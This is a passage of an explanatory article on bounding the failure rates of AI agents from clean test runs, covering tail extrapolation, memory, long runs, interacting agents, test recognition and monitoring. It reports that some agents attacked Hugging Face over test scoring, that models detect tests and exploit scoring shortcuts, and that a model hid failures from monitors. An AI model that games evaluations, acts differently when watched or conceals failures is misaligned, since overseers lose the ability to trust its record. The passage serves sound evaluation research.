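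The method depends on the line staying straight. In *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* shape, which gives a straight line. The worst queries would be more dangerous than forecast if the tail were heavier, and less dangerous if it ended at some maximum. Ten points are too few to distinguish the three shapes reliably.

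The tail may also contain a separate group of queries that the sample missed. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains an unusual combination of words that nearly always causes a failure. We would expect two such queries among 100,000, but a sample of 1,000 would include none about 98% of the time, and we couldn't then detect the problem from its ten highest scores.

The rule of three doesn't need this assumption, but it gives a much weaker conclusion. After 1,000 clean answers, it allows up to 300 harmful ones in the next 100,000. The tail method can forecast whether to expect one harmful answer or 100, but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most a thousandfold. They suggest the line could extend to the billions of queries a widely used model receives, but nobody has checked this.

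### Three premises and the changes that break them

All of these methods assume that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the test cases come from the conditions in which the system will be used. The company's three planned changes affect these assumptions differently.

| Change | Independent trials | Unchanged system | Tests drawn from the conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|
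| Memory updates | Fails, because later runs share earlier notes | Fails with every update | Fails if the test starts with an empty memory |
| Larger reasoning budget | Can hold between runs, but not between steps of one run | Can hold | Fails if the test stops sooner |
| Interacting agents | Fails once one agent can influence another | Fails if they alter each other's notes or tools | Fails if the agents took the test alone |

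Trials may not be independent even in an ordinary test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report results at or near zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. If the company runs 100 bugs 30 times each and whether the agent fails depends mostly on the bug, its 3,000 clean runs provide little more evidence than 100 independent runs would. The bound on the failure rate is then closer to 3 in 100 than to 1 in 1,000. Readers cannot calculate a bound from a reported 0% without the number of trials.

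If the agent has memory, the first two premises both fail. If ten copies of the agent each complete 300 jobs without an accident, the company has 3,000 clean runs but only ten histories. If the company fears a bad lesson that would spoil every later job, like the refund rule in the customer-service simulation, ten clean histories are still consistent with up to 26% of histories going wrong. Butler and Finelli mention in a footnote that testing is even harder when the failure rate changes over time, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000 after 10, 50 and 200 updates, the company would need 3,000 clean runs at each point, with notes from many separate histories.

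A larger budget mostly affects the third premise. Suppose a test run has 100 actions and a run in use has 5,000. Then 3,000 clean test runs contain 300,000 clean actions. If every action carries the same risk, this gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per action, which is 1 in 1,000 for a test run but about 1 in 20 for a run in use. If the risk grows as a run goes on, as some evidence on long runs suggests, the true figure for a run in use could be higher.

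When an agent makes many attempts, the risk also depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study dangerous tasks that an agent has to complete in stages. Testers often start the agent at each stage to see whether it can pass that stage alone. Suppose a task has four stages, the agent has a chance p of passing each one, and it makes B attempts in use. If every failure sends it back to the start, its chance of finishing is roughly Bp⁴. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24. While the chance of finishing is small, making ten times as many attempts multiplies it by 10 in the first case and by 10,000 in the second.

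Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a published test in which two Google models failed all ten runs at each of four stages. They calculated, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The limit was 185 attempts if each failure erased the agent's progress, but only 10 if the agent kept its progress. An agent with persistent memory may be closer to the second case.

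Both figures assume that no earlier event can raise the agent's chance of passing a stage above its chance in the test. This assumption fails if the agent learns from its attempts, or if a single cause affects its success at several stages. Suppose that in 1 deployment out of 100, a leaked password lets the agent pass every stage, and otherwise it passes none. Each stage tested separately has a 1% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing two stages in two attempts, but the real chance is 1 in 100.

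When agents interact, counting each one as a separate trial may be wrong. If 1,200 isolated agents complete a test without an accident, the upper bound on the chance of an accident is 1 in 400 per agent. If the agents can exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face, the test is a single trial of one group. One trial without an accident gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a group will fail.

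### When the model recognises the test

The third premise can also fail if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. The model may then behave more carefully than in normal use, and a clean record would then describe only its behaviour in tests.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Because this is a general trend, the company would need to measure how often its own agent recognises a test, and how much the agent's behaviour then changes, to correct its results.

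Suppose the agent recognises 90% of tests and never deletes a branch when it does. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs then provide evidence about normal use, and the bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In general, if the agent recognises a share r of the tests, the bound becomes

3 / (n(1 − r))

A high recognition rate alone does not invalidate a test, because the original bound of 3/n still holds if the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises the test. But if the model recognises every test and might behave differently when it does, no number of clean runs can put an upper bound on its failure rate in use.

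Recognising a test can also make agents behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently did so mainly because of how the test was scored, a motive they would not have in ordinary work. This is evidence that a test can change what agents do, but one incident does not show how often that happens.

A test can misrepresent normal use even if the model does not detect that it is being tested. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of runs on 15 agent benchmarks. In 67.0% of the records from one benchmark, Frontier Science, they found evidence that the test had exposed a shortcut and that the agent had exploited the scoring. An agent can copy a published solution without detecting that it is in a test, and may then fail on a company's private software, for which no published solution exists.

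### What realistic tests and monitoring can correct

The company can make its test more realistic by using copies of its own software and bug reports it has already received. This removes some of the signs of a test, but the agent may still notice a difference from normal use, and old reports may not resemble later bugs.

Deleted branches are too rare to compare directly between testing and normal use, but the company can compare more common lapses. Suppose the agent falsely claims to have run a check in 2% of 3,000 test runs and 6% of 3,000 runs in normal use. Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the test almost certainly differs from normal use in some way that affects how often this lapse occurs. Equal rates would be reassuring about this lapse, but the agent might still behave differently in testing and normal use in the rare situations that lead to a deleted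 branch.

Monitoring the agent in use largely avoids the problem, because the cases are real. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method during this monitoring too. The highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model had come to a harmful answer, and developers could update the forecast as new queries arrived. The researchers have not tested this, but it would make the forecast less sensitive to differences between test queries and real ones. The forecast would still not predict a sudden change in what users ask, such as attackers adapting their queries to the model.

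The company learns from monitoring only by accepting some risk. After n clean runs in use, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so another n runs could bring up to about three expected failures. Expanding to ten times the total would add 9n runs and could bring up to about 27. Doubling the total at each stage is therefore much safer, although it takes more stages. Three deleted branches may be acceptable if the company has backups, but even the first stage may be too risky if a failure can't be reversed.

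The monitor also has to detect the failures, including any that the agent tries to hide, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. The company can check this by mixing records of known accidents into those the monitor reviews. If the monitor finds only 60 out of 100, the company should divide its bound by 0.6, which raises 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600. This correction assumes that the monitor finds new kinds of accident as easily as known ones. If the company replaces the model, it has to restart its count of clean runs.
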